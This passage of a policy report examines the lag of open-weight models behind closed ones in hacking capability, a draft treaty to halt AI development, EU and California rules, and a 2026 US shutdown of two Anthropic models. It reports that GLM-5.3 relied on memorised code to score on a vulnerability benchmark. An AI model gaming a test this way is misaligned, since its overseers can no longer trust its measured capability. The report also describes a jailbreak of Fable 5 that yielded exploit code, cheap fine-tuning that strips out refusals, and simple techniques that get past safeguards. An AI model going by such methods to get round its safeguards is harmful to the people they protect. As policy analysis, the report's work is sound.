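The lag for a given model also depends on the task. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. On The Last Ones, a simulated network, it got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because AISI has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and a model may get stuck on a network either because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't keep to a long plan. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on AISI's short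 tasks and eight months behind on CAISI's broader set.

Even on similar tasks, the choice of tests and how they are combined can change the estimated lag by a few months. CAISI placed GLM-5.3 about four months behind the American frontier in hacking, while Barry's index put the same model six to seven months behind. These methods are not precise enough to support a policy that depends on the difference between four and seven months.

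Most of these figures also describe the gap on the day an open-weight model comes out, when it is smallest. If nobody releases a better open-weight model for three months while closed models keep improving, the gap grows by about three months, then shrinks suddenly with the next release. AISI found that the lag fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026, but this finding rests on a small number of releases, so it is too early to call it a lasting trend.

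Capabilities take longer to reach ordinary computers. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single gaming chip costing less than $2,500 could run models as capable as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. The estimate was based on tests of general knowledge and reasoning, not hacking. Epoch AI also says that developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer.

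### GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview

The most direct evidence of a short lag is Anthropic's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, about four months after Anthropic's partners got Mythos Preview. The 12 and 14 per cent mentioned earlier are success rates on ExploitBench, the V8 benchmark that AISI and CAISI also used. Kumari reports that they represent 50 and 56 successes in 410 attempts. A difference of six could easily be chance, and Lbath and colleagues describe the two models as indistinguishable on this test.

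However, GLM-5.3 had not caught up with the best closed model, because by August Anthropic had a newer one, Mythos 5. eWeek reports that GLM-5.3 beat Mythos 5 on CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether models can find known vulnerabilities, but scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench against 78.0 per cent for Mythos 5. (These scores are higher than 12 and 14 per cent because they include credit for each stage of an exploit, such as crashing the program or reading its memory.) Whether GLM-5.3 appears ahead of the frontier or well behind it therefore depends on the benchmark.

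The comparison with Mythos Preview matters more to a government worried about a particular danger. If a model was dangerous enough to restrict in April, a downloadable model with the same capability in August is a problem, even if the newest closed models are much better by then.

### Benchmark scores and real use

Two models with equal scores can differ in how useful they are to an attacker. Some of GLM-5.3's success may reflect what it had memorised. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that when Irregular tested whether the model could find vulnerabilities in open-source code, code recalled from memory contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs examined. The test's rules allowed this, but memory would not help the model in this way with private code it had never seen. GLM-5.3 also did much worse than leading closed models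 in Irregular's simulated attacks. In one separate test, closed AI completed all 12 scenarios, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*.

The lag also depends on how reliable the capability must be. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. If one success is enough, Kimi K3 had caught up, but it still lagged for an attacker who gets only one chance before the victim notices.

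GLM-5.3 works on real software as well as on benchmarks. Epoch AI found that it could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Kumari reports that a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, combined two known flaws into an exploit for Chrome in eight hours for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention.

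People may also be slow to use what is available. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (June 2026) reported that many of the AI-made exploits seen in real attacks were still poor, and that attackers' skill lagged behind their ambitions. None of the estimates in the table measures this added delay.

The measured lag may nevertheless overstate the delay for an attacker without special access, who can use closed models only with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues report that in Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time but never worked against safeguarded Claude models. The downloadable model may therefore be the first one that is useful to such an attacker, with no earlier useful access to a closed model from which to measure a lag.

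### Does biology follow the same timetable?

AISI warns against generalising from its hacking results to other capabilities. The lag could be longer in biology. A model can practise hacking millions of times because a computer can check each attempt in seconds, whereas a laboratory experiment may take weeks and need equipment, materials and someone to carry it out. A second developer may therefore struggle to produce the training signal that Z.ai used for GLM-5.3. It can still train on published papers and another model's answers, which teach a model to answer biology questions but provide less evidence that its advice works in practice.

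OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss give some indication of the lag for answering questions. An altered version of the model roughly matched o3 on outside biology tests, and gpt-oss was released about four months after o3. But OpenAI built both models, and an independent developer would not have had its data, staff or methods. The result shows how soon a company can publish something close to its own recent work, but it is little evidence of how soon a rival could match that work.

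A longer lag in biology might not leave enough time to prepare. Software companies can sometimes fix a flaw within days. According to The Decoder, Amodei argues that a capable enough model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defences would take years even in the best case. If he is right, a two-year lag in biology might help defenders less than a six-month lag in hacking.

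### What the lag would imply for GPT-6.2 Astra

On 1 December 2026, the UK institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The test had no active defenders, the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, and a setup error gave the model more initial access than intended.

If open-weight models follow in hacking after four to eight months, as most of the estimates suggest, a downloadable model would match this result between April and August 2027, counting from the report. The 14-month lag from documented use would move that to February 2028. The count could arguably start earlier, because the institute found that the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, could do the same, and Epoch AI was already reporting that model's record scores on 12 September. Four to eight months from then would be January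 to May 2027.

These dates are illustrations, not forecasts. In July, AISI said it could not predict from its measured lag whether open-weight models would repeat the large advances made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.3 has since matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, but it succeeded in three of Irregular's 13 scenarios, which suggests that open-weight models will take longer to match it at attacking whole networks. The lag could also shrink if training costs fall faster than before, or grow if Chinese developers cannot obtain enough chips. An organisation that needs a year to replace its vulnerable systems needs to start before it knows which of these dates is right.

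## What would a halt on new development leave in place?

Downloadable models will catch up with today's best hosted models only if somebody trains them. A halt, meaning a rule or agreement that stops the training of more capable models, could therefore keep some capabilities from spreading further. It would do much less about the models that people already have.

The most detailed proposal for a halt is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Under their draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent artificial superintelligence, defined as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The researchers admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet. But they wrote it out article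 by article, with a commentary, so they had to decide what to do about existing models.

### Limits on training, chips and research

Scher and colleagues measure training in FLOP and set a lower cap on further training of an old model than on training a new one.

| Computation used in training | New model | Further training of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Allowed without notice | Allowed without notice |
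| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | Needs approval and monitoring |
| 10<sup>23</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | Banned |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Banned | Banned |

To get approval, a developer would have to submit its training code and give inspectors supervised access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. The coalition could make exceptions, such as for medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

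These limits would mean little if people could train models on unmonitored hardware, so any group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own more. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>, the threshold for the ban on new models. The ceiling for existing models would be easier to break with unmonitored chips, because at the same speed 16 H100s would reach 10<sup>23</sup> in about ten weeks.

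Better algorithms let a developer do more with the same computation, so the draft also restricts research. The restrictions cover better ways to train general-purpose models, ways to spread training across many small sites, and improvements to the design or manufacture of AI chips. A coalition office would decide which projects to ban and which only to monitor. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted. Officials would check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking their employment and placing auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, which would make compliance easier to check.

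### What happens to existing models

The draft would let people keep running the models they already have. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Two of these are the downloadable DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, at about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The draft would bar companies from training either one again from scratch, but anyone with a copy could keep using it. Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that it is feasible to stop large modifications of released weights, but not to stop people from using them.

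They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for a limit set below what already exists. Their draft does not require anyone to scrap a model, though, whereas the treaty required the naval powers to scrap dozens of warships that exceeded its limit. Such a requirement could hardly be enforced for models, because nobody can verify that every copy is gone.

Scher and colleagues could accept this because they did not consider the existing models very dangerous. They wrote that, as of August 2025, these models did not obviously seem capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer just by running. A halt agreed in December 2026 would leave more capable models in place, including GLM-5.3.

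### How old models can become more dangerous

After a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can make the model more capable by training it further, building better tools around it or running it for longer.

The clearest example of further training is teaching a model to reason. In February 2025, researchers published s1, a set of 1,000 questions with step-by-step reasoning, and used it to turn an ordinary open-weight model with 32 billion weights into a reasoning model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the draft would leave unmonitored. Even at full speed, the chips could have performed only about 2.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations in that time, 1/400 of the amount that would need approval.

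The same method should work on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in July 2024, before OpenAI had released its first reasoning model. If the computation rose in proportion to size, the run would take about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, roughly a thirtieth of the level that would require approval. 16 H100s don't have enough memory to adjust all 405 billion weights, so the user would have to train a small number of added weights instead. Anyone who evaluated the model in July 2024 would have missed whatever it could do after training on a dataset published seven months later.

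The draft would be better at stopping the training that first produces a new skill. DeepSeek made R1 by training its earlier model V3 to reason. Scher and colleagues estimate V3's training at about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and R1's at about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>. These rough estimates suggest that the extra training may have taken several times the 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP that the draft would allow for an existing model. Once one model has the skill, however, others can learn it from a small set of examples, so a limit on computation does less to stop the skill from spreading.

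Removing a model's refusals also takes too little computation for the draft to cover. Training uses roughly six operations per weight per token, so 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP is enough to train Llama 3.1 405B on about four billion tokens. The fine-tuning attack that O'Brien and colleagues used against their filtered models needed 300 million tokens.

People can build better tools around a model without any new training. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for instance, was available for about six months before anyone documented a system that used it to find flaws with expert accuracy, so when it was released, governments had no record of what it could do with the right tools.

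The draft only partly addresses this. The commentary would extend the research restrictions to algorithms for running models, but the draft's definition of frontier methods leaves out techniques that do not change the weights, such as new ways of prompting. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a new prompting method could make an old model perform much better, and they want the coalition's technical staff to watch for this. However, the article on testing covers only models produced by training declared under the treaty. A government that adopted the draft would do well to extend that article to old models that nobody has modified.

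Users can also get more out of a model by letting it reason for longer, or by having it try a task many times and keeping the successful attempt. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, it succeeds at least once in *n* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At GLM-5.3's 12 per cent success rate in building exploits, ten attempts would give a 72 per cent chance of at least one success. The real gain is smaller, because 12 per cent is an average over many flaws and the model may never be able to exploit some of them. Still, an attacker loses little more than computing time on failed attempts.

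### Which developments governments could undo

A halt is easiest to defend if it prevents things that governments could not reverse later. Barnett lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and rates how easily each could be reversed.

| Rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Chip owners evade monitoring; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse international inspection; nobody deters or punishes violations |
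| Difficult to reverse | Governments lose track of existing chips; they lose track of new chip production; developers learn to train models across many small sites; research restrictions fail; society comes to depend on AI; geopolitics changes |
| Almost impossible to reverse | Algorithms keep improving; new kinds of AI or longer inference make training limits less effective; a developer trains a catastrophically dangerous model; such a model gets out; a dangerous model that can run and copy itself without people gets out |

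Most of the entries in the bottom row are knowledge or files, which are easy to copy. Chips are hard to find once they have spread, but they eventually wear out. Political decisions are easier still to reverse, at least in principle. The ratings are judgments, and some could easily be different. For example, Barnett rates the spread of untracked hardware as difficult to reverse but writes elsewhere in the paper that it might be effectively irreversible.

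His definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes models that could cause catastrophic harm directly, models that could help develop such a model, and models that somebody could modify to do either. Under this definition, a developer cannot show that a published model is safe by testing only the published version. It would also have to consider what others might turn the model into, including by using methods that do not exist yet.

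Barnett does not claim that the world has already reached the bottom row. He writes that nobody knows where the points of no return lie and that governments may recognise one only after passing it, so he concludes that they should act early. That is reasonable if early action imposes little burden, as tracking chips may, but the same uncertainty is a weaker argument for a measure as burdensome as a halt lasting decades.

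### Why small clusters would need monitoring

Inspectors enforcing a treaty that only limits training can concentrate on large clusters, which are fairly easy to find. With current methods, training also needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so inspectors could fit a data centre with slow cables that allow it to run models but not train large ones.

A halt on new development does not help if the danger comes from running a model that already exists. Thirteen H100s can hold a one-terabyte model, so the clusters that the draft leaves unmonitored are big enough to run the leading open-weight models. To prevent them from running a model of that size, the coalition would have to lower the limit on unmonitored clusters to twelve H100s. It would have to lower the limit to five to prevent the use of Llama 3.1 405B at one byte per weight, and even that would not prevent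 the use of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which fits on a single chip.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that clusters of this size would be hard to find. They expect authorities to locate clusters with more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those with more than 1,000 within ten days, and those with more than 100 within a hundred days. They expect finding the rest, down to 16 chips, to take two years, and they list the time for finding single chips as "Never".

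Even when inspectors can reach a cluster, someone has to find out what the chips are doing. Barnett describes two methods. Monitors could look for forbidden work, such as designing a biological weapon, or they could check that the chips run only approved models. The first method requires some knowledge of what users are asking, and a harmful request can look much like a legitimate one. The second is less intrusive, because inspectors need to know only which model is running, but it would mean banning unapproved models even for harmless purposes.

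AI companies already monitor the use of their hosted models, for instance to detect attempts to make biological weapons. Scher and colleagues doubt that this monitoring is comprehensive, and warn that it may become less reliable as models improve. Even this monitoring is absent when someone runs a downloaded model on their own chips, because no company can see the requests. This is why Barnett thinks containing a dangerous model after release could become effectively impossible.

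Longer inference may be easier to control. Barnett points out that an old model that becomes dangerous only when it uses a great deal of computation may need a large cluster that the authorities already monitor. A halt with hardware monitoring could limit how many copies of an old model someone runs at once, though it could not stop a small group from running a single copy. This would help against an automated search for thousands of software flaws, but not against someone who needs a short set of instructions for a weapon.

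### What current laws ask of existing models

The European Union and California have passed much milder rules than a halt, but these too concentrate on what developers do next.

The EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI regardless of when the system reached the market (European Commission, 2025). The Act is more lenient towards older "high-risk" systems, such as some used in employment or education. According to the text as amended in July 2026, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the high-risk rules cover systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the rules start to apply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

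The amendment also postponed the start of these rules, to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, if at least one unit of a system lawfully reached the market before the relevant date, the provider can keep supplying other units of the same type and model under the old conditions.

Providers of general-purpose models, including those behind chatbots, have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the EU AI Act if their models reached the market before 2 August 2025. Providers of newer models have had obligations from the start. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, providers of older models need not retrain them or make them unlearn anything where this is not feasible, though they must disclose and justify any missing information.

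The European Commission has a stronger power over general-purpose models. Under *Article 93*, it may ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall one. This could matter a great deal for a hosted model, but the request goes to the provider and does not reach copies on other people's machines. People who alter a downloaded model take on a provider's duties only in some cases, according to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*.

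California's SB 53 sets a much higher threshold than the draft treaty does. The version enacted in September 2025 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, including the developer's own later training. DeepSeek-R1 was trained with about 1/25 of that amount and gpt-oss-120b with about 1/20, so neither counts as a frontier model under the law.

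A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one, but not for an existing model it leaves unchanged. Other duties apply to existing frontier models too. Developers with revenues above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk from their frontier models, and every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident involving one within 15 days. For models below the frontier threshold, the law only encourages such reports.

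The California legislature anticipated the gap, stating in the law's opening findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be needed. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. A lower threshold could require developers to report on older models, but it would not restore their control over published copies.

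### Is a halt pointless once dangerous models are out?

Some critics think it is already too late for a halt. *The Perils of Pausing AI*, a Washington Free Beacon opinion article, argues that "pausers" cannot stop the spread of downloadable hacking models because Chinese hackers have already used one against Taiwanese government websites. It adds that no sensible leader would give up advanced cybersecurity tools in the hope that others would punish an attacker.

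The critics are right that a halt would not take today's hacking models away from attackers. Organisations would still have to repair vulnerable systems, and a government that presented a halt as protection from these models would mislead the public. A halt could also do some harm by depriving defenders of better tools for finding and repairing flaws, unless the coalition made an exception.

A halt could still be useful. Its main purpose in the draft by Scher and colleagues is to prevent models far more dangerous than the current ones, and those models would be just as dangerous even though hacking models already exist. The draft also permits the use of existing models, so nobody would have to give up current tools.

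A halt could also slow the spread of capabilities that now exist only in hosted models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra's ability to break into a well-protected network. A developer would probably need a large training run to produce a downloadable model that matches it, and the treaty would ban that run. Defenders with access to the best hosted models would then keep an advantage over attackers who depend on downloaded ones. The advantage would not be permanent, because somebody could still steal a hosted model's weights or teach an old open-weight model some of the same skills within the treaty's limits.

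The effect of a halt would depend largely on which countries took part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. An agreement between the United States and China without enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years before the next competitor caught up. China's participation would be especially important for downloadable models, because Chinese companies publish many of the most capable ones.

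The Washington Free Beacon also points to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, under which the number of nuclear-armed states rose from five to nine. Scher and colleagues reply that the treaty generally gets credit for keeping the number lower than it would otherwise have been. Both claims can be true, but the treaty's record is less reassuring for their own proposal, because they believe a single superintelligence anywhere could be catastrophic. By that standard, a treaty that only reduced the number of countries building one would fail. It could still succeed for a government that only wanted to delay the next generation of hacking models.

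## What happens when a government orders a hosted model switched off?

Hosted models are the easiest to withdraw once they are in public use. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to end foreign users' access to its two newest models. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone within hours and began to restore them two weeks later.

### From launch to settlement

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Any customer could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners for defensive security work.

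Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. They used it to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) relays the account of David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused.

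On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to give access to either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available.

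Anthropic objected the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It described the jailbreak as narrow and the vulnerabilities as minor and already known, and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases by all leading developers. Anthropic did accept that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a statute that sets out a fair and transparent process.

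Officials described a much greater danger. Sacks said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports an official's explanation that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Most of the public technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing the problem down.

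On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for its own foreign staff and for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over which other partners could have Mythos 5.

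As part of the settlement, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic says the classifier stops Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic also promised the government early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. The new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users also found that Fable 5 now refused basic biology questions.

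### What the shutdown took away

The shutdown was fast because Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled every authorised copy. Customers still kept whatever Fable 5 had produced for them in the three days before the order.

The shutdown was also much broader than the order required, since Americans lost access along with everyone else. Transformer argues that officials intended this and used export controls because they knew Anthropic could comply only by switching the models off completely. Security teams lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, and Axios reports that the shutdown weakened allied countries' cyber capabilities.

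It is less clear whether the shutdown kept a dangerous capability from anyone. Anthropic repeated Amazon's tests on other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If this is right, an attacker could have got the same help from Opus 4.8, which stayed online throughout. The new classifier sends the requests it blocks to Opus 4.8.

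Officials may have worried about what a better jailbreak could do. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model, and only the safeguards kept those abilities from Fable 5's users. The company expects someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour, although nobody had found one for Fable 5 by 30 June. Switching off Fable 5 removed that risk while the shutdown lasted. Switching off Mythos 5 is harder to justify on these grounds, because its users were organisations Anthropic had approved for defensive work.

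Part of the problem was that nobody had agreed how serious a jailbreak must be before a government should act. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could obtain it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first measure, though the government would presumably have disputed that.

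### What customers used instead

The best available evidence on developers switching between models is thin. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, tracked traffic on OpenRouter, a service through which developers buy access to hundreds of models. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7 per cent in the week it released Fable 5 to 17.6 per cent in the last week of June. The share of Z.ai's new downloadable model, GLM-5.2, rose from zero to 6.7 per cent. *Quantitative Analysis* concludes that Z.ai took most of the business that Anthropic lost.

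The daily figures only weakly support this. Traffic to Z.ai's existing model, GLM-5.1, fell from about 63 billion tokens a day to between 36 and 50 billion over the three days after the shutdown, which included a weekend. It should have risen if developers had rushed to replace Fable 5. Traffic jumped on 16 June, the day Z.ai announced GLM-5.2. Many developers may simply have wanted to try a new model that cost a tenth as much as Fable 5.

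Anthropic also kept most of its traffic. It handled 5.95 trillion tokens in the week of the launch and 5.63 trillion in the last week of June, a drop of about 5 per cent. That was still more than the week before the launch, when it handled about 4.6 trillion. Customers had used Fable 5 for only three days, so many probably went back to an older Claude model.

Other models could come close to Fable 5 on ordinary work. *Zhipu’s GLM-5.2 is the new top open model* reports that when OpenRouter combined the answers of three cheaper models, the result came within one percentage point of Fable 5 on 100 research tasks. Neither that test nor the traffic data can show what attackers did during the shutdown.

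### Is using a hosted model an export?

Lutnick used export law, which had never been applied to a model in this way. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in his letter. One lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence. The department can impose such a requirement by writing privately to a single company, without first consulting the public.

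These powers cover exports, so the order was lawful only if giving someone access to a hosted model is an export. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Rozenshtein thinks this rule fits model weights best. It could therefore apply to a foreign engineer at Anthropic who handles the weights, but a customer receives only the model's answers, while the weights stay on the company's servers.

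Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat that exchange as a release of the model. The bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. In three earlier opinions, it also found that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing controls do not cover it.

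The government could answer that a foreign company can copy many of a model's abilities through distillation, so access amounts to a release. Harvard Law Review disputes this by comparing access to a model with access to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. People can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet giving object code to a foreign national in the United States does not count as an export.

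A second argument is that some of the model's answers are themselves controlled technology. Rozenshtein finds this plausible for answers containing information needed to build or use cyberattack tools. But the argument would justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's safeguards could not block such answers. It therefore depends on how serious the jailbreak was, which the two sides disputed.

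The order was also unusually broad. The military-intelligence rule applies to particular countries, including China and Russia, but Lutnick's order applied equally to users from Britain and Canada.

No court ruled on whether the government had this power. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The power may be useful to the government even if a court would have rejected it. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau can limit the spread of their models if they do not follow the voluntary testing process the president set up in June. Also in June, OpenAI gave its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request.

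### Who could order the next shutdown?

The EU already has a separate power to withdraw models, and American lawmakers have considered several such powers. These differ in who decides and what the decision-maker has to show.

| Power | Who decides | What they must show | Which models |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls, as used in June 2026 | The Commerce Secretary | An unacceptable risk that the item will reach foreign military intelligence, or a need for interim controls on an emerging technology | Any model named in the letter, if access counts as an export |
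| EU AI Act | The European Commission | That the measure is necessary and appropriate | General-purpose models on the EU market |
| FRONTIER Act (bill, July 2026) | The Commerce Secretary | An imminent catastrophic risk | Models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
| Anthropic's draft bill (October 2026) | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable and imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of damage above $1 billion | In the framework behind the draft, models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP from large developers |

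The European Commission has broad formal power to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may first open a discussion with the provider and accept binding commitments instead of making a request. This process suits a long dispute about compliance better than an emergency. A request also covers only the European market, so a provider could comply and keep serving the model elsewhere.

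The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, was still in committee when LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) recorded its status. It would use the same damage and casualty figures as Anthropic's draft. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, help with a weapon would count towards a catastrophic risk only if that help is "not otherwise publicly available". Whether people could get the same help elsewhere would therefore become a legal question. If Anthropic is right about Amazon's report, that report alone could not have justified an order under the bill, and the government would have needed evidence about what else Fable 5 might do.

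The bill, published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), would also allow narrower orders, limited to particular users, purposes or ways of accessing a model. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. A developer that violated one could face a penalty of up to $10 million a day.

But these protections might come too late to matter. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, and it could last 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing, but the Secretary would have 30 days to decide. Until the Secretary made the order final, courts could review it only on constitutional grounds. The June shutdown lasted less than three weeks, so a similar one could end before a judge looked at the evidence. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding.

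The bill would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A future Secretary might still try export controls by citing a different reason, such as foreign military use. Congress would need to close that gap to prevent a repeat of the June letter.

Anthropic's draft bill would require a judge to rule before a model is shut down. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and that no other federal agency could suspend a model. The draft builds on a framework Anthropic published in June. Quartz (2026) reports that the framework covers companies earning more than $500 million a year from AI or spending more than $1 billion on AI research.

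Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considers the draft's shutdown power significantly weaker than the FRONTIER Act's. But Zvi Mowshowitz's post *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* also quotes him as saying that weaker powers might make sense if one does not trust the executive to use them responsibly. The June case gives some support to both stronger and weaker powers. Officials acted three days after the launch, and such speed could be vital if a model really were about to cause a disaster. But they acted on disputed evidence, against a company that was already fighting the administration in court. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) traces that conflict to Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes.

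After the draft leaked, Anthropic said it would revise parts of it. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said the aim was to let the Commerce Department, supported by an independent evaluator's assessment, ask a court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. Cimino's statement appears in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, also by Mowshowitz.

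In July, Rep. Ted Lieu's office (2026) announced another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow them down or shut them off. Anthropic could already do this for all its customers at once, but not for foreign nationals alone.

### Can a provider exclude only the dangerous users?

A provider has to know who its users are before it can exclude only some of them. An internet address gives at best a rough location, and many foreigners live in the United States. An identity document can establish citizenship, but the June order exempted permanent residents, so Anthropic would have needed proof of immigration status too. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many people also reach a model indirectly, through their employer's software or an automated agent.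 The provider may then see only the employer's account.

Lutnick's second letter avoided this problem by approving whole organisations, including their foreign employees. Anthropic then had to restore access for a list of known customers, without establishing every user's nationality. This is practical for a restricted model like Mythos 5, but nobody could vet the hundreds of millions of people to whom Anthropic had made Fable 5 available.

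A provider also learns little from an identity check about what someone intends to do. A criminal may have no record, use another person's documents, or buy an account from someone who has passed the check. Some resale is open and legitimate. In July, the Singapore company MixRoute (2026) advertised Fable 5 to customers who had no subscription with Anthropic. A provider can require resellers to check their own customers, but it then relies on them to do so carefully.

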